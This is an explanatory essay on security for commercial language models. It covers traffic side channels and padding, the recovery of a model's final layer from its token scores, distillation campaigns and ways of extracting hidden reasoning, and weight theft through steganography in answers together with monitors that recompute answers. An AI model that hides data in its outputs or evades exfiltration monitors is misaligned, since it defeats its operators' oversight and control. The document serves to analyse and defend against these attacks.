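In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models that they ran themselves. A classifier that saw only the answers' traffic told apart six kinds of request, such as summarising and writing code, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The conversations used only 60 different prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on the full range of real requests.

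They also recorded the traffic of teams of AI agents, which call a model many times during a job. When the classifier could see all of a team's traffic with the model, it was about 85% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task the team was doing. When it could see only one agent's traffic, its accuracy was still 67% to 78%, depending on how the team was organised. Even after the researchers removed all information about sizes, the classifier was 54% to 59% accurate from the timing of the calls. Padding alone would therefore not hide what a team of agents is doing.

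### What padding, grouping and dummy packets cost

A provider can add bytes to each message, send several tokens together or mix in dummy packets. The table lists results from tests of these defences, but the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. McDonald and Bar Or report their precision-recall score for GPT-4o mini, while Wei and colleagues report the share of the 50 known questions identified.

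| Defence | Tested by | Extra data | Extra delay | Attack before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | Small | Almost none | 97.5% → 92.9% |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 5 to 8 times the text | Almost none | 100% → 27% for REST; near guessing for two other methods |
| Padding to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 230 times the text | Almost none | Reduced to guessing (2%) |
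| Groups of 5 tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | None | Wait for 5 tokens | 98.2% → 94.8% |
| Groups from 20 passes | Wei and colleagues | None | Wait for 20 passes | 100% → 52% for REST; 65% → 9% and 49% → 11% for two others |
| Dummy packets | McDonald and Bar Or | Total traffic 2 to 3 times as large | Almost none | 98.1% → 93.3% |

The small drop from random padding is more useful than it looks, because detecting rare topics requires a very low false-alarm rate. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure service without padding. If one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, a detector that found a tenth of those conversations would have been right in only 2.3% of its alarms. McDonald and Bar Or think that, with current techniques, the attack is no longer a practical risk after padding, but better classifiers could change that.

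Grouping five tokens worked better on most other models the researchers tested, and they couldn't explain why GPT-4o mini was an exception. At 50 tokens per second, sending tokens in groups of five would update the screen ten times a second, which few users would mind.

The 230-fold increase for fixed padding counts only the bytes of text. DeepSeek's chatbot also sends 102 bytes of fixed data with each message, so the full message would grow from about 107 to 1,126 bytes, or roughly elevenfold. An answer of 500 messages would take about 560 KB, less than many photographs. A medical or legal service could reasonably accept the extra traffic.

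Fixed padding still leaves the number of messages and the pauses between them visible. To hide the pauses too, a server has to send data at a constant rate, using dummy data whenever the model has nothing ready. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) reports that BuFLO, a defence of this kind, more than doubles the bandwidth. Sending the complete answer at once is simpler and removes the token-by-token record, but the user of a model that writes 50 tokens per second would wait ten seconds for a 500-token answer.

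### Which services have protection

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Azure add random text in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral similarly uses a field called "p". Some other providers declined to act or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, though an eavesdropper who only records traffic would leave little evidence.

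Zhang and colleagues found that the chat websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grouped tokens and padded packets. DeepSeek's website did neither, and a classifier correctly identified 98% of the time which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. They reported that OpenAI's API only grouped tokens, but padding is now on by default, according to OpenAI's developer reference page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. Developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

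A provider's padding protects only the connection to the developer's server. In many apps, that server removes the padding and streams the answer to the user one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues identified the medical topic 73% of the time from GPT-4o's API traffic, but 92% of the time from the traffic of a chatbot built on GPT with a common web framework. Developers therefore need to pad or group tokens on the connection to the user as well, and should check the packet sizes by recording the traffic on that connection.

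Users can turn off streaming where the service allows it. Microsoft's announcement of the attack, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also recommends a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. A VPN can hide from the café's Wi-Fi operator which chatbot someone is using, but it doesn't necessarily disguise the pattern of packets. *SkillWatermark* describes an attack that uses specially chosen prompt terms to make the traffic easier to recognise, and that still works through a VPN.

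## Limiting what a model's answers give away about the model

Padding protects a conversation from outsiders, but the customer still receives the answers and can collect millions of them to study the model. Some customers do this to get the weights themselves. Researchers have calculated one layer of a commercial model's weights from the scores it gives to tokens. Others only want a model with similar abilities, which they can train on the answers. Neither method requires stealing the weight file, a threat the next section covers.

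### Calculating a layer from token scores

Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Its earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get the scores:

z = W·h

The length of h is the model's width, usually a few thousand. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which can have 100,000 tokens or more. The long list of scores therefore depends on a much shorter list of numbers, h. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to recover W.

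In this example, a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 5). The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| never | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
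| always | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 15 |

Column C equals column A plus twice column B. Any further prompt would also give a column that combines A and B, because its hidden vector has only two numbers. The attacker finds only two independent columns, however many prompts they send, and concludes that the width is 2.

Columns A and B also reveal most of the information in W. Side by side, they form the matrix W·G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker can't work out G from the scores, because a model with the final layer W·G and hidden vectors G⁻¹·h would produce exactly the same scores.

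Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition to measure how much each independent direction contributes, then looked for a sharp drop in those contributions. The drop came at 2,047 for an open model with a width of 2,048. They found 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, and then showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

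Commercial APIs don't return all the scores. In early 2024, OpenAI's API gave the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens to encourage or block certain words. A log probability is the token's score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that reply, so the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

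Suppose an API shows only the two most likely tokens for prompt A, "always" with a score of 7 and "maybe" with a score of 4. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to "never", which raises its score from 2 to 12, so the API now shows it. Its log probability is now 5 higher than that of "always". Subtracting the bias gives −5, the difference between the original scores of "never" and "always".

With five log probabilities per reply, each query reveals four new scores, because one token serves as the reference. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and a model with a width of 4,096 requires at least 4,096 prompts, or about 100 million queries in total. Finding only the width takes about 4.2 million queries, because scores for slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt are enough.

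Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

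OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 per weight after fitting the unknown matrix G. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted replies can only make the width look larger. Carlini and colleagues' paper doesn't confirm or refute this guess, because OpenAI asked them not to publish the number.

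### Why the attack stops after one layer

The final layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model. The attack works on this layer because the layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, and the API reveals the result. The earlier layers contain attention and other nonlinear steps, which the attacker can't undo with the same linear algebra. The attacker also knows the inputs to the final layer only up to the unknown matrix G. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the earlier layers.

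They also see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and Finlayson and colleagues don't expect it to improve a competitor's model. The width is a trade secret but a poor guide to a model's size. Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model with that many active parameters could have many more in total.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The simplest fix is to remove the bias setting, but customers use it to control the format and wording of answers. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control. A provider can also refuse requests that combine a bias with log probabilities. The attacker then has to adjust the bias until each token becomes the most likely, which makes the attack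 about ten times as expensive. Another defense is to add noise to the scores, but this makes them less useful to everyone.

Finlayson and colleagues think providers should consider leaving the scores available. The set of possible score vectors differs from model to model, so customers can use it as a signature. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt. If both change, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the model. Without scores, a customer can't use this test to catch a reseller who swaps in a cheaper model.

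### Copying abilities from text

A competitor can distill a model without seeing any token scores. It sends prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. For an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 10%, that word adds 2.3 to the total. Raising the probability to 60% reduces this to 0.5. Over many answers, the student learns to handle similar tasks as the teacher does. It doesn't acquire the teacher's weights, and it can have a different size and structure.

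The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the competitor obtains and how much computing power it has for training. It also warns that a student may acquire dangerous abilities without the teacher's safety measures.

The reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is especially useful for training other models. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI tested this by training two groups of student models from the same base model, one on the exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers can see. The first group generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, but the visible answers can still be used as training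 data.

### The campaigns that companies reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mainly targeted Claude's coding, software tool use and reasoning. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

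Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven laboratories. It gave these totals for five of them:

| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Copying reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Copying reasoning; answering its own customers |
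| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Copying reasoning; answering its own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Copying reasoning; cleaning and grading training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Turning its own users' sessions into training data |

Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such transcripts. It accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding requests from some of their customers to Claude, including confidential company data and working passwords.

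Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, account data and the timing of requests. In Moonshot's case, it says account data matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence is more specific than a large number of requests from China would be, but outsiders can't check the underlying records.

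The totals also depend on which accounts Anthropic links to a laboratory. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that, in an earlier letter to US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba. Anthropic's later total for May to July was more than five times as large. Even at the reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, July could have added only about 93 million, which is too few to explain the increase. Anthropic probably linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

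OpenAI has made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a campaign, under way by early July, to extract models' hidden reasoning. The operators got the models to reproduce the reasoning without breaking any encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

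Google published a report on distillation attempts earlier in the year. In December, The Information reported in *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, citing people with direct knowledge, that Chinese developers were turning to Google's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy. If so, one company's defences shift some of the distillation to another company's models.

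The US government supports the companies' accusations. ASIS International reports that a White House memo described coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of accounts. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew.

When TechInformed reported on the February accusations, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to them publicly. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

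### How much a rival gains

The three US agencies call distillation the "core" of the accused companies' development and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much those exchanges improved a model. The developer of a student model also needs a base model, other training data, computing power and skilled staff. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

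The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek could have used it to train a later version of V3, but not the original R1.

A convincing measurement would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the teacher's answers and one without. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models. OpenAI's experiment comes closer to this than a count of exchanges does, but it compares exact reasoning with summaries and doesn't show how much a Chinese model improved. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

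Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse and support tighter controls on exports to China, so they have a reason to emphasise distillation over their rivals' own work. That doesn't make their accusations false. The evidence for large-scale collection of their models' answers is much stronger than the evidence that it explains the rivals' progress.

### Telling copying from ordinary use

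Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins, since developers everywhere use distillation. The training method can be the same whether or not the teacher model's owner agrees. Anthropic objects to the lack of permission and the use of false identities.

A single request rarely shows whether the sender is trying to copy the model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely, which any analyst might send. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But volume and repetition aren't enough to identify copying, because an honest company that uses one template to label 50,000 documents also sends many similar prompts.

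Limiting how many requests each account can make does little against a large network of accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop this would make the service useless for a programmer whose coding agent calls the model hundreds of times a day. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 860 requests per account per day at its peak, so a limit could have slowed it, but would also have affected heavy users.

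Providers therefore look for accounts that share payment methods, send requests at coordinated times or use the same prompt structures. According to 新智元, OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, often removing a whole network at once. This disrupts a network more than banning single accounts, but some honest people may lose access too. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

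Identity checks make it slower to replace banned accounts. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Because only suspicious accounts are checked, most customers are unaffected, but some honest users will have to hand over documents or leave. The checks also don't stop someone using an access key stolen from a real company. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse with keeping their products easy to access.

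The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This is harder on honest customers than a ban, because a wrongly suspected customer may receive worse answers without knowing why, while someone with a blocked account can appeal. The agencies also say that the accused companies test the quality of the answers they collect, so those companies may notice the change.

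### Hiding the reasoning

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the exact text. Hiding the exact text is difficult because the model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Anthropic's API gives the customer a reference to the stored reasoning, and the customer sends that reference back with the next message. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek submitted these references in new sessions and got Claude to write out the stored reasoning.

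Anthropic responded by stopping new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the stored reasoning. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI drops the reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message. OpenAI also checks what the model sends to outside tools, since an attacker could ask the model to put its reasoning there. Honest developers often shorten old messages to save money, and under OpenAI's rule the model then has to continue without some of its earlier reasoning.

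OpenAI reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But attackers can try many methods and keep those that work. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. At a 0.2% success rate, 12,000 attempts would yield about 24 successes.

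O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an agent is going wrong. Before an agent deletes a file or makes a purchase, its reasoning can show that it has stopped following instructions. A summary may leave out the step that would have revealed this. A provider could show exact reasoning to customers whose identity it has checked, though one of them might still sell the transcripts.

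It is difficult to stop someone from training a student on purchased transcripts, because honest customers may have written the prompts for their own purposes. A watermark could at least help trace the answers. The provider uses a secret key to slightly favour certain tokens, which leaves a statistical pattern in long texts. A student trained on enough of this text may reproduce the pattern, and the provider can then test the student's answers for it. Finlayson and colleagues' signature wouldn't help, because the student has its own final layer.

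A watermark doesn't prevent distillation, and a competitor can weaken it by rewriting the answers or mixing them with other data. The watermark also restricts the model's choice of words for every customer. In code and short factual answers, where there is often only one good next token, the provider has to choose between a weak watermark and worse answers.

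## Keeping the weights inside the data centre

A thief who copies the weight file gets the model itself rather than the imitation a competitor could build from its answers. The thief can run it without paying, read every token score and retrain it to remove its safety measures. The owner can't shut off a stolen copy the way it can close an account, so it has to prevent the theft or notice it before the transfer is complete.

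### How weights get out

To steal weights, attackers can exploit a software flaw, like the one CERT/CC reported in SGLang's weight-transfer feature. They can also log in with stolen credentials, take a job at the company, break into one of its suppliers, or steal a disk. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) catalogues these routes and defines five security levels. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Picking AI's Brain*, counts 38 routes in nine categories. The first category, running unauthorised code, includes attacks on flaws that already have a patch.

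The levels depend on which attackers a system can stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, co-written by the chief executive of the security company Irregular, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels as follows:

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
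|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most of those attackers' top-priority operations |

Even at SL5, an operator can only make a plausible claim to stop the strongest attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework from weights to research know-how. RAND judges that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the practices that the lower levels require, but this is a guess about the industry and doesn't place any particular company at a level.

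### The 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes them as a handful of users in a private Discord group. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and located the model partly from details exposed in a data breach at another company, Mercor.

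Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor or affected its systems. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also use other unreleased models. The group had access to a running model, not to its weight file, but the case shows how outsiders can use a supplier's login to get around a company's own restrictions.

In October, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which retells a Washington Post report, the agents exploited third-party business software and reached meeting notes, salary details and Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales,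 HR and IT systems, as Chowdhary (2026) also reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached the weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may not cover the whole effort.

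Cathedral presented the findings as a warning to American companies. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the national-security implications, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but said such connections are a risk for every company.

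On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a camera, which filmed one of its engineers checking behind the television. The authorities arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had "no indications" at the time that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. The FBI was still investigating when he first appeared in court on 13 October.

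In the October cases, the public evidence about the weights comes mainly from the companies' own statements, which are only as reliable as their logs. Both intrusions could also have exposed something other than weights. RAND notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal a valuable research method. Limiting network traffic helps protect a very large file, such as the weights, but doesn't prevent that kind of leak.

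### Limiting outgoing traffic

A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. At 100 megabits per second, a thief needs about 22 hours to copy it. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes 93 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

A limit on outgoing traffic works even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, an attacker can't send out more than that, whatever method they use, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. The operator has to enforce the limit on separate equipment, because an attacker who has taken over a server could remove a limit set there.

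An operator cannot block all outgoing data, because customers need their answers. A token takes about 17 bits to transmit, so a server that writes 5,000 tokens per second needs only 85,000 bits per second for text. At that rate, sending out 1 TB of weights would take about three years. But an attacker who controlled 1,000 such servers could send a different part of the weights from each one and finish in about a day. The operator therefore needs a limit for the whole data centre as well as for each server.

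Compressing the answers allows a lower limit. A language model can predict most words in a text from the words before them, so a compressor that uses one needs to store only what the model failed to predict. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chatbot text to 18% of its size in tokens with a general model, and to about 10% with small add-ons trained for different subjects. The receiving computer has to reproduce the compressor's predictions exactly, because small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of the text unreadable.

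They also tested a much stricter arrangement, in which a weaker model outside the secure area asks the valuable model ten yes-or-no questions, receives only the answers, and writes the reply. On problems that the weaker model had failed and a stronger one had solved, this corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers, depending on the test. But the weaker model often did about as well when it answered its own questions. On a set of programming problems, for example, it corrected 36% alone and 38% with help. A provider couldn't yet replace its normal service with this arrangement.

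### Hiding weights in the answers

An inference server has to send out answers, and an attacker who controls it can hide data in them. At many points in a sentence, two words would fit almost equally well. The attacker can make the server choose between them according to the data to be sent, and the answer still reads normally. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account receives the text and recovers the data. Hiding a message inside innocent material is called steganography.

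Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long such a theft would take:

T = M / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the stolen file in bits, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data, and N is the number of accounts the attacker controls. The assumed values are ten pages of text per account per day (240,000 bits), a share of one tenth, and up to 200,000 accounts. With 200,000 accounts, the attacker gets 4.8 billion bits of hidden data a day, and stealing 1 TB takes about 4.6 years.

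The assumed number of accounts is high, about eight times the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories in February. With only 24,000, the theft would take 38 years.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights before sending them. If compression makes the stolen copy run worse, the thief can repair it with further training. The table shows the trillion-weight model at two levels of compression. The last column uses Brown and colleagues' assumptions about accounts and hidden data.

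| Bits per weight | File size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | Hidden in text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days | 4.6 years |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 13 days | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 63 GB | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 3.4 months |

The evidence on whether a model keeps its abilities after such compression is mixed. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text.

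They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might remain usable at 0.1 bits per weight, 160 times smaller than at 16 bits. For that model, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test its answers, so a defender shouldn't treat 160-fold compression as established. The middle row of the table is a reasonable planning assumption, and the last row is a pessimistic one.

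The outcome also depends on how likely the defender is to notice the theft each day. If that chance is 0.1%, as Brown and colleagues assume, a thief who needs 240 days succeeds 79% of the time. If it is 1%, the thief succeeds 9% of the time. The calculation treats the chance as constant, although a thief who sends more data would probably be easier to notice.

Images can carry far more stolen data than text. One image per account per day raises the outgoing data about 51-fold and cuts the time needed to extract the weights from 4.6 years to 33 days. Providers can reduce this risk by running the image generator on separate machines and letting only text leave the servers that hold the language model's weights.

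Brown and colleagues also tried to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Another method regularly transforms the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that parts stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can undo much of this transformation with linear algebra, although rebuilding a whole model appeared much harder than rebuilding one layer.

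Their third method hides a 128-bit mark in a layer's weights that records where and when the copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. Investigators who obtain the stolen weights could use the mark to identify which data centre to examine, but it can't stop a theft.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

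The owner can detect data hidden in the model's answers by running the model again. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, the gateway records each prompt, its answer and the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server reruns the model on a random sample of these records and checks whether it gives the same answers.

Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the one with the highest total. Suppose "rash" and "skin" have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the answer should contain "skin". If the recorded answer contains "rash", something has changed the choice.

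An honest server sometimes chooses a different word too. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends on which other requests are in the batch. If the totals for "rash" and "skin" were almost equal, rounding could change which word the server chooses, but it is less likely to explain the change if the totals differed by 0.1.

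The check takes less processing time than generating the answer did. The server already has the complete text, so it can process all the tokens together, as in prefill. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill throughput at typically three to ten times that of normal generation.

For a model with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that their method would limit an attacker who avoids detection to less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. At that limit, stealing a 1 TB model from a server that sends about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. This estimate assumes the weights can't be compressed. Compressing them to 1.15 bits per weight would cut the 200 days to about 29.

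The estimate also depends on a trustworthy checking server, logs that nobody can alter and a sample that the attacker can't predict. If the attacker knew which answers the owner would check, they could hide the stolen data in the others. Recomputing answers doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a USB drive.

Rinberg and colleagues did not specify how to combine suspicious tokens over time. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) judged tokens one at a time and raised the alarm at the first one the rule classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers, and it missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed.

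Their own method collects evidence across answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a suspiciously large gap, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how much each answer changes the score. If q is 5% and λ is 10, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.5 and any other answer halves it. If 5% of an honest server's answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average.

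The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different minimum gap, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The probability that an honest server triggers the alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while the traffic and software resemble those used to estimate q, so the operator has to recalibrate after a major change.

In tests on four models, the method detected every attack by someone without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can change only the tokens that were nearly tied. Against that attacker, the method detected every attack on one 32-billion-parameter model at 0.026 hidden bits per token. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, where honest mismatches were more common, it detected nothing within 250 answers for that reason, even at 0.030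 bits per token.

At 0.030 bits per token, sending out 1 TB would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. This kind of monitoring therefore protects large files much better than small secrets, so operators should keep passwords and keys off the inference server wherever they can.

### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

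Confidential computing protects the weights by running the model in a trusted execution environment that covers the main processor and the GPU. The owner encrypts the weight file and keeps the decryption key on another machine.

When the server starts, the processor produces an attestation by hashing the software in the protected environment and signing the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The owner's key server sends the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hash matches one on its list of approved software. It sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

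While the model runs, the processor encrypts what it writes to main memory, and the system encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU. Encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU should cause most of the slowdown. A model that fits in the GPU's memory crosses that connection only once, when it loads, and prompts and answers are small by comparison. The slowdown will be greater if weights or cached results regularly move in and out of the GPU, so operators should measure it with their own model and traffic.

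Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. An approved version of an inference engine may contain a remote code execution flaw. An attacker who exploits it runs code inside the protected environment, where the weights are readable. The operator still has to close ports, install patches and limit outgoing traffic.

### Attacks on the memory connection

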